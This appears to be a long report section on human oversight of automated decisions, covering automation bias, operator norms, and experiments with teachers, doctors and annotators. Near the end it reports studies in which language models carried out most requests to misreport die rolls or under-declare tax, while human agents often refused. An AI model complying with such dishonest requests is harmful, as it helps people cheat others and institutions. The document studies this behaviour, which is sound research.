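- **About the technology:** the system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people and machines together:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; operators have a workable way to override; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
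- **About people:** operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

Some of these are true in some workplaces; explanations, for example, do sometimes help. The list is therefore most useful as a set of questions to ask before blaming anyone. In the Basque Country, police officers and later judges used a scale that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret it and were unsure how much weight to give the scores. A judge who just followed a score there may have decided badly, but it is hard to say which norm the judge broke. In the UK in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm, so testing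 its members' vigilance would have been pointless.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. These can serve as a checklist, but some are easier to observe than others.

The operator's power to override the system is the easiest to check. A tester can enter an override in a copy of the system and see whether the outcome changes. Some Polish employment advisers had this power formally, but their managers forbade them to use it, so the tester should also ask what happened to the last few people who overrode the system. Access to the facts is partly observable. The tester can see whether the screen shows the relevant information and check a log to see whether the operator opened it, but must ask the operator questions to find out whether they understood it.

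Self-control can be checked indirectly. If an operator catches most planted errors at the start of a long shift and few at the end, the cause is probably fatigue. The EDPS's version of the four conditions replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. This change loses a useful distinction, because an operator can have full authority to override the system and still be too tired to think clearly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) does cover fatigue, with a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions.

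Fitting intentions are the hardest to observe. The EDPS describes them as a commitment to address risks while considering the interests of everyone affected, and logs do not record such a commitment. Testers can only observe what operators do when the wrong decision would be easier or more profitable for them.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Two operators can approve the same wrong output and deserve different amounts of blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak and strong forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the operator knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

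In one of their examples, a system classifies a nodule on a patient's lung as benign. The nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's long history of smoking are both reasons to investigate further. A radiologist shows weak automation bias by discharging the patient without checking either one. The bias is strong if the radiologist notices both, concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, and still discharges the patient, believing the system must know better.

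Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence. The radiologist did not mean any harm, but ought to have looked. The radiologist was negligent only if someone with the expertise the role requires could have found and understood the evidence with reasonable effort. If the evidence was in a separate database that takes ten minutes to search, and the hospital allowed two minutes per scan, the radiologist was not negligent, though the hospital may have been. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a military AI system. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the wrongful deaths resulted from misuse of the system, not from automation bias.

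In the strong form, the operator does look at the case, so the failure is not negligence. Jovchevski and colleagues object that people who make high-stakes decisions owe those affected a justification that concerns their particular case. The radiologist can only reply that the system is usually right, which is a fact about the system, not about this patient. They consider an error made this way worse than the same error by a fully automated system. The patient's injury is the same in both cases, so the difference has to be that the hospital broke its promise that a doctor would judge the scan.

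They also argue that strong automation bias undermines the operator's autonomy, because the operator acts against his or her own judgement. But they concede that an operator who is unsure, and who has good grounds to trust the system more, may be acting consistently.

That concession applies to much ordinary work. Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and an expert in 80 percent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those 26, or about 69 percent. An expert who knows nothing else about the case should therefore follow the AI, and will still be wrong in nearly a third of disagreements through no fault of their own.

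An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows why this is a problem for the definition. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but the experts may have reasoned the same way in all 67 cases, so a worse estimate does not by itself show that the decision to defer was bad.

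A better test is whether the operator had a specific reason to distrust the machine's output in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. His general trust in the AI may be reasonable, but he had a good reason not to trust this rating. He is to blame for ignoring that reason, even if the applicant later defaults.

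Some people follow a machine they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. This is not automation bias, and much of the blame belongs to the institution that made independent judgement risky. An employer needs more than the final decision to tell these cases apart. A log of what the operator opened helps to identify the weak form. A privately recorded judgement can reveal deference, and an interview may show whether the operator deferred out of trust or fear.

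### Fairness, care and accountability at a hotline

A supervisor at a child-welfare hotline like Allegheny's, for example, can confirm or override the software's default decisions. The table restates three principles for this job. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

| Principle | Operator norm | Observable act | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
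| Fairness | Do not let a family's ethnicity change the decision when the allegation and history are the same | Deciding pairs of test reports that differ only in ethnicity | Share of pairs decided differently, and which group did worse | At most 10 of 100 pairs differ, with no clear lean against one group |
| Care | Do not confirm a default before comparing it with the caller's account and the records | Confirming or overriding planted defaults, some of them wrong | Share of wrong defaults corrected (H) and of right defaults overridden (F) | H of at least 80%, F of at most 2% |
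| Accountability | Give a reason drawn from this case | Writing the reason next to the decision | Share of sampled reasons that a colleague can verify in the file | At least 95% |

The pass mark for care comes from the formula for final error. If 5 percent of defaults are wrong, a supervisor who just meets both marks leaves an error rate of 2.9 percent. Allowing F to rise to 5 percent would raise the error rate to 5.75 percent, which is worse than the 5 percent the agency would get by confirming every default. Because the formula counts all errors equally, an agency that fears a missed child far more than a needless investigation should set a separate mark for each.

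A pass mark also has to allow for luck. A supervisor who corrects exactly 80 percent of wrong defaults in the long run will fail an 80 percent mark on a test of 20 planted errors about 37 percent of the time. With 50 planted errors and a mark of 35, that supervisor passes 97 percent of the time, while one whose true rate is 60 percent passes about 10 percent of the time. Checking F takes more cases. A supervisor would have to leave about 150 right defaults alone, with no mistaken overrides, before the agency could be reasonably confident that F was below 2 percent, so most agencies would have to pool results across a team or over many months. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as the real ones.

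Fairness needs a more careful choice of measure. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment example from Langer and colleagues, in which an AI's provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on any fixed ratio. The numbers are also too small to show much. A random draw of seven applicants would give women three or fewer of the interviews exactly half the time. With 500 men and 500 women and the same selection rates, a gap this large would occur in only about one random draw in a thousand.

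Even a gap that large would not show whether it came from the AI, the pool of applicants or the person who approved the list. Matched pairs isolate the operator's contribution because nothing else differs between the two reports. Some inconsistency is normal, so the direction of the differences matters more than their number. If ten pairs come out differently and nine or ten of them go against the same group, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such an uneven split only about 2 percent of the time. A supervisor could still pass this test while the agency treated groups unequally. For example, if poor families have longer records because they use more public services, a consistent supervisor will send investigators to them more often. The people who chose the tool and its thresholds are responsible for that disparity.

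For accountability, "The caller described a bruise, and the record shows two earlier injuries" would count as a reason, since a colleague can look up both facts. "High score" would not, because it could appear next to thousands of decisions. This requirement is close to the duty of justification that Jovchevski and colleagues defend. It would not stop someone from deciding first and looking for a respectable reason afterwards.

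The EDPS checklist contains many of the same measures, including error detection rates, disagreement between operators, and accuracy and speed on planted anomalies. It suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10 percent. It sets no pass marks for operators, and the EDPS presents it as a tool for self-assessment rather than formal compliance. The checklist also measures how often operators override the system, which is of little use unless the agency knows which overrides were right.

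### Motive and disagreement

One objection is that these checks measure behaviour, while ethics also concerns motive and judgement. A supervisor might correct every planted error because she fears for her job, and write excellent reasons that were not her real ones. Experienced and conscientious people also disagree in hard cases, so there may be no right answer to score against.

The point about motive is correct, but it matters less than it seems. The family at the other end of the call needs a careful decision, whether the supervisor makes it out of compassion or fear of dismissal. Motive matters to the agency mainly because it affects what she will do when nobody is checking, which the agency can partly test. If she can't tell planted cases from real ones, good conduct on the planted ones is evidence of how she handles the real ones. The agency can also compare her decisions in quiet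 weeks with those in weeks when she is behind on a target and confirming defaults would save her time. If her standards hold when lowering them would benefit her, the agency has about as much evidence of her good intentions as anyone has of a colleague's. It still won't know how she would act in a situation that no norm anticipated, where her motives might matter a great deal.

Disagreement is the more serious problem, because operators would lose marks for good judgement if the answer key were wrong. It is best to score the operator's decision only when the right answer is clear, and otherwise to score how the operator reached it. The agency could give each test report, without the machine's score, to ten experienced supervisors. If at least nine agree, and their answer is consistent with the law, it becomes the right answer. If they split six to four, either decision passes, and the tester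 instead checks whether the operator read the records, dealt with the strongest evidence on the other side, gave a reason that a colleague can verify, and sought a second opinion. The EDPS checklist supports seeking a second opinion, since it recommends that more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions and that organisations have a procedure for resolving disagreements.

Courts already work in much this way. Courts of appeal can overturn a judgment because the judge refused to hear one side or gave no reasons, without claiming that only one verdict was possible. They can hold judges to these standards even though nobody has independent access to the correct verdict. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, without such access, the outcome of a legal procedure can only be assessed through another legal procedure, and they present this as an obstacle to proving automation bias.

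A panel can share a prejudice. Ten supervisors who have all learned to distrust a certain kind of family will agree about it, which is a reason to include people from outside the agency. The test also leaves out reports on which the panel splits, so it covers less of the job as hard cases become more common. It covers nearly all of a supervisor's work if the panel splits on 5 percent of reports, but if the panel splits on half, a perfect score shows only that the supervisor gets the easy half right. An agency that publishes the score should also publish the share of reports the test covers.

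## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong AI

Experimenters can avoid disputes over which answer is correct by building the right answer into the task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) did this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the model for many later experiments. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others without it. At planned moments the aid either failed to report an event or recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed events that students without it noticed (omission errors), and many followed its wrong recommendations although the correct readings were in front of them (commission errors). Researchers still count both types of error.

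### What each comparison group adds

In the standard design, people judge a series of cases with advice they are told comes from an AI, and the researchers make some of the advice wrong on purpose. The researchers often write all the advice themselves, which lets them decide exactly which answers are wrong.

The share of people who accept wrong advice doesn't show how many were misled by it, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers therefore compare them with people who get no advice, correct advice, or the same wrong advice from a human. Suppose 30 percent of people get a case wrong with no advice, 50 percent after wrong advice from a machine, and 45 percent after the same wrong advice from a colleague. The machine's wrong advice raises the error rate by 20 percentage points, but only five of those points are due to its coming from a machine. The other 15 are due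 to anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift toward any suggestion they are given.

The machine may still be useful. If people err in 50 percent of cases after wrong advice but only 10 percent after correct advice, and the machine is wrong in one case in ten, people who use it will get 14 percent of cases wrong, less than half as many as they would alone. An experimenter who showed people only wrong advice would see only the 50 percent error rate. Few experiments include every comparison group, which limits what can be concluded from their results.

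### Teachers and a mark that was plainly wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review an exercise in their own subject that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list on the screen showed which of the exercise's five parts were correct. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of each group that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

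The table gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark.

| The suggested 5 was | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22 percent when the mark was harsh, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, county and experience. Without adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Both estimates are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The result for lenient marks is even less certain, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found a statistically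 significant difference between them.

The label seems to have made less difference than the suggested mark itself. That mark was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, which they could have found by counting ticks. Every group saw a suggested mark, so it is hard to say how much of this error was due to anchoring. Some teachers may also have departed from the checklist on purpose, since several commented that marking should allow for illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, notes that a general habit of marking upwards would bring teachers nearer to a fair mark of 8 and further from a fair mark of 2, which may explain why their marks were further from the fair mark in the lenient version.

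Why would people defer to a harsh machine in particular? Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. After marking, the teachers had rated the grader on five qualities, and the researchers calculated that perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the effect of the label and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. (The two overlap, which is how they can add up to more than 100.)

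The ratings do not fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. If the AI label widened the gap by lowering perceived ability, then teachers who thought less of the grader must have ended up further from the fair mark. Deferring to a grader because it seems competent would have the opposite effect. The order of the questions is also a problem, since teachers who had just let a mark stand had a reason to rate the grader highly.

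The effect of the label on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. It was small and not significant among their counterparts. According to Monash's account, younger and more confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, but the evidence for this is weak. The intervals for some groups overlap, and a larger difference between the two labels does not mean a group corrected less overall.

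*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Megalokonomou was most surprised by the contrast between what the teachers said and what they did. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03. An employer who surveyed these teachers would have found them sceptical and might have expected them to review the AI's grading carefully.

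### Doctors who could have learned from their patients

The Greek teachers could see at once that the mark was wrong, but often an operator can discover a system's error only by watching how its cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover an error this way. Each of 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was in fact meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

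The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Each physician therefore treated about ten fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group, which meant about five fewer recoveries, since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Afterwards the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

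Oddly, the physicians judged the drug's effect almost perfectly in the group they had undertreated. One likely reason is that they had left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated, compared with only about three in the other group, so they had more chances to see how patients fared without the drug.

The feedback was also weaker evidence against the AI than it may seem. A typical physician saw results for about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other. Samples that small could not rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points in recovery, so it was not unreasonable to go on believing that the classification meant something. Withholding the drug from low-sensitivity patients is harder to defend, because those who got it recovered far more often than those who did not, and the physicians had no information about side effects or costs that would justify holding back. Some may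 have realised this only near the end.

In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78 percent of the highly sensitive patients and 37 percent of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. Here the evidence against the drug was strong enough for a careful observer to reject ratings that high.

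The AI may not have caused this, however. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues did not test physicians who saw unclassified patients, or physicians who believed that a human specialist had done the classifying. In an earlier version of their experiment, members of the public behaved in much the same way, although they were not explicitly told that the classification was an AI's. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that medical training does not protect people from a misleading label than that a label misleads people more when it comes from an AI.

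### When correcting an error takes work

Changing a mark or withholding a drug took the participants no extra effort, but in many jobs an operator who disagrees with the machine has to fill in a form or find the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report cites, tested how this extra work affects reviewers. The researchers recruited 2,784 US residents online to extract greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports, a common kind of data work. Each person reviewed ten figures supposedly suggested by an AI. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy.

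People who had to supply a correction let more wrong figures through, as would be expected if they were saving effort. This means that an employer can make reviewers less critical by requiring corrections, without saying anything about trusting the AI. The bonus had no consistent effect. That is a little surprising, since reviewers who are saving effort should try harder for money, but earlier research on paying annotators for accuracy has also had mixed results.

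Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance, ahead of age and other demographic characteristics. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so the task could not have influenced the answers. Sceptical participants caught wrong figures more reliably and were more accurate overall than those who favoured automation.

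Vinas and colleagues also expected attitudes to matter, but neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their view of this particular system predicted how closely they followed it. Sample size may explain why the two studies disagree, since a sample of 105 people could reveal only fairly large differences of this kind. Another possible reason is that the physicians answered the attitude questions after the task. The Greek result is compatible with both findings, because it describes a group of teachers who were sceptical on average and is little evidence of whether the more sceptical among them did better. Beck and colleagues also did not assign attitudes at random. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so making enthusiasts more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

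### Experts who give the machine too little weight

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment, in which people overrated their own information, had already found something similar among radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from real patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, made its own mistakes, with no errors planted by the researchers. They scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

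By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their assessments and those predictions fell by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

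The researchers then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own assessment and to the AI's evidence. Someone who combined the two correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own assessment 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an abnormality, and the AI then produces a result that is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two assessments are independent, the chance should rise to 69 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would put it at about 34 percent.

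The AI's help made radiologists less accurate when its own prediction was uncertain. Giving good evidence too little weight shouldn't cause this, because it wastes some of the evidence but shouldn't make anyone worse off. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a different mistake, which is treating the AI's opinion as independent of the radiologist's own although both come largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 15 percent of patients have some condition, and a faint shadow on the image leads the AI to put the chance at 30 percent. Taken alone, that is mild evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has seen the same shadow and thinks the chance is 50 percent should probably take the AI's lower figure as a reason for doubt. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists tended to give higher probabilities with it than without it, although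 correct reasoning would have lowered them.

Individual results also varied widely around the average, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that for most patients it would be best to leave the diagnosis to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

Danish family doctors were even more reluctant. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 of them, from about a fifth of the country's primary care clinics. Each doctor read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the chance of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again. The researchers told a random half of the doctors that the result came from a dipstick, a cheap urine test that they use all the time, and the other half that it came from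 an AI tool. They told both groups that the result would be positive for 80 percent of patients with an infection and negative for 60 percent of those without.

Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from doctors who barely changed their estimates. Of those with the AI, 34 percent changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7 percent of those with the dipstick. Overestimating the dipstick's accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because before the experiment the doctors had, if anything, rated it slightly below the accuracy figures they were given.

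Doctors who did use the AI reacted about correctly to its positive results but too little to its negative ones. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third. Starting from a 50 percent chance, a positive result should therefore raise the estimate to 67 percent and a negative one should lower it to 25 percent, which is a bigger change. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Like the radiologists, they also counted evidence twice. When Huang and colleagues told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, they still reacted to the two together almost as strongly as if they were separate.

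The patients were invented and the researchers chose the results at random, so no diagnosis was right or wrong, and the study could not test whether doctors catch errors. But it does show a weakness of tests that contain only wrong advice. A doctor who ignores every AI result would do very well on such a test but would get no benefit from the tool in practice.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Was the machine's advice ever right? | What they measured |
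|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | AI's mark and the same mark from a colleague | No | Distance from the fair mark |
| Vinas and colleagues | Patients with different AI labels | The labels carried no information | Use of the drug and belief in it |
| Beck and colleagues | More and less work to correct; bonus and no bonus | Yes | Errors missed and right answers spoiled |
| Agarwal and colleagues | AI's prediction and no prediction | Yes, with natural errors | Distance from a panel of specialists |
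| Huang and colleagues | AI's result and the same result from a dipstick | There was no right answer | Change in the doctor's estimate |

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments made different comparisons. In the Greek experiment, teachers deferred to a harsh AI more than to an equally harsh colleague. In the radiology experiment, radiologists deferred to an AI less than its accuracy warranted. The same person could do both, by giving a colleague's opinion far too little weight and an AI's opinion slightly more, but still too little.

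What people know about the case also matters. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues were treating an invented disease, so at first they had only the AI's label to go on. Radiologists and family doctors were doing familiar work, and either had their own view before they saw the AI's answer or could form one from the image. It would make sense for people to rely on a machine when they know nothing else and to resist it when they have an opinion. This doesn't explain why the Greek teachers, who had complete information, still left much of the error in place. But they may not have been relying on the machine for information. They had the answer in front of them, so letting the mark stand looks more like reluctance to overrule somebody, and they were nearly as reluctant to overrule a colleague.

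The experiments also differ in how easily people could check the advice. A teacher could check it in seconds, and a data worker could check it by reading a table. A family doctor must wait two to four days for a laboratory culture to find out whether a patient has an infection. Better information would help the doctor but would have done little for the teachers, who already had it. For the data workers, the obvious remedy is to make corrections less work.

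The more dangerous direction of error varies. Teachers deferred to the AI's harsh judgments. Danish doctors gave too little weight to the AI's reassuring findings, yet radiologists benefited most clearly from the AI when it predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong. A hospital can't assume from the teachers' results that its staff will accept an AI's alarming findings and question its reassuring ones.

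Participants also had different information about the AI they used. Danish doctors learned that the tool would wrongly flag 40 percent of healthy patients, which gave them little reason to trust it, although the same figure did not put them off the dipstick. The radiologists had read that their AI performed about as well as qualified specialists, and had studied 50 examples of its output. The physicians treating the invented disease knew nothing about how their AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and may well have assumed that it had been tested.

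People's general knowledge of AI may matter too. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment in nine countries in which people identified aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern is general, a group could show either aversion or automation bias on average, depending on how much its members know about AI. The pattern might also fit the Greek teachers who considered themselves good with technology, but only if they knew a little about AI and not a lot, and the researchers measured only their confidence.

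### What a short test leaves out about a working year

Researchers make the AI wrong far more often than a good system would be, because testing people on rare errors takes too long. The radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. If the AI were wrong in 1 percent of cases, a radiologist would need to assess 2,000 patients to encounter 20 errors, which would take about 93 hours. With an AI that is wrong half the time, the same test takes under two hours.

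But the best reviewer depends on how often the AI errs. As the formula for final error showed, when the AI is rarely wrong, an operator who corrects 60 percent of wrong outputs and spoils 2 percent of right ones does far better than a suspicious colleague who corrects 85 percent and spoils 10 percent. If the AI is wrong in 30 percent of cases, the suspicious colleague does better, with a final error rate of 11.5 percent against 13.4 percent. The sceptics in the annotation experiment, some of whom saw at least three wrong suggestions out of ten, might therefore be the wrong people to review a system that rarely errs.

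People also become less likely to notice errors as errors become rarer, as the research on visual search showed, so a short test probably overstates the proportion of errors that people would catch at work. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses may add to this. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths first. This is the usual order at work, where a new tool may perform well for weeks before anyone sees it make a serious mistake. They also cite research that found people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms humans. A single error might therefore change how an operator treats a tool for months, and a seven-minute survey in which each teacher gives one mark cannot show that.

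Artificial conditions are not always a serious problem. The radiologists in the experiment were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Danish doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey also tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to comparable patients. These checks suggest that people brought their normal skills and habits to the task, but they don't show how the same people would behave on a night shift with a queue of patients, or with a manager who asks them to explain every disagreement with the software.

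The effect of familiarity is the hardest thing to predict. Danish doctors trusted the dipstick after years of using it, and those who accepted the AI tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations more. A doctor who has seen laboratory cultures confirm an AI's predictions a few hundred times might come to use it as sensibly as the dipstick, but might also stop ordering the cultures.

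## Experiments on whether AI changes moral conduct

The teachers and doctors in those experiments had little to gain from a wrong answer. Some operators stand to gain from one, hold a prejudice, or have to decide whether somebody dies. In those cases, a machine may affect whether they do what they know is right, as well as whether they notice an error. *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, describes four roles in which machines can influence ethical behaviour: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. For operators, the most relevant experiments concern the delegate, which does what a person asks, and the adviser, which recommends what to do.

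### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report die rolls and paid them one US cent per point reported, so they could earn more by cheating. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60. The operator norm was to report the number seen and not have a machine report anything else. The rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could score each person as honest, a partial cheat or a full cheat. In the original version of the task, people roll in private, and researchers can detect cheating only from a group's average.

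In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three instructed a simple program to report for them, in different ways:

- **Explicit rules.** The participant stated what the program should report for each of the six numbers. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program. In one set the reports were accurate, in another some were too high, and in the third they were all sixes.
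- **A broad goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Honest (approximate) | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a broad goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

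In the second study, with 801 people, those in the last three groups could choose to report for themselves. The table counts only those who delegated, about half. The first study is better evidence of causation because its participants didn't choose whether to delegate, but the two studies had almost the same results.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest, which often leads them to turn down a dishonest gain. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial only has to say that they want profit, and the program works out which numbers to falsify. But writing explicit rules leaves no room for denial, so this does not fully explain why about 25 percent of the people who wrote them cheated, compared with 5 percent of those who reported in person. The researchers had not expected this difference.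 Perhaps people find it easier to set up a lie once, in advance, than to tell it ten times.

The 15 percent figure also overstates how dishonest people were. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Moving the dial one position away from accuracy counted as partial cheating, although it added only about four cents. The main results still held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of the three categories, and when they relabelled the dial. Vague goals therefore seem to increase cheating, but it would be misleading to say that 85 percent of people became cheats in any serious sense.

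A broad goal is more ambiguous at work than in the experiment, where false reports were the only way to raise profit. A manager who tells a pricing system to maximise revenue may expect it to stay within the law. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing. That goal alone does not show whether a landlord who used the algorithm wanted prices fixed. An inspector could check a norm such as: "When you give a system a target, rule out the improper ways of reaching it that you can foresee."

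### Asking a person and asking a machine

Many people now instruct machines in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, for both a human agent and a machine. Participants judged that about 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40 percent did, which suggests that some participants hinted at cheating they did not want to admit requesting.

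Participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people to. A fourth study, on tax, found only a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. Delegating to a machine instead of a person therefore does not seem to increase cheating much, and how people instruct the machine matters more.

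The human and AI agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Developers have since replaced all four, so current rates may be quite different. Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little for three of the four models in the die-roll task. Of the warnings tested, only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, made those three models' reports mostly honest. A developer would have to write a separate ban for each kind of task.

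An organisation that replaces a clerk with software therefore loses someone who might have refused. Of ten requests for outright cheating, human staff who behave like these participants will carry out at most four, and software that behaves like these models will carry out at least six. People may also choose a dishonest system without giving it any instructions. When participants in a further study chose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A company that buys whichever tool gets the best results, without asking how, could also end up choosing a dishonest one.

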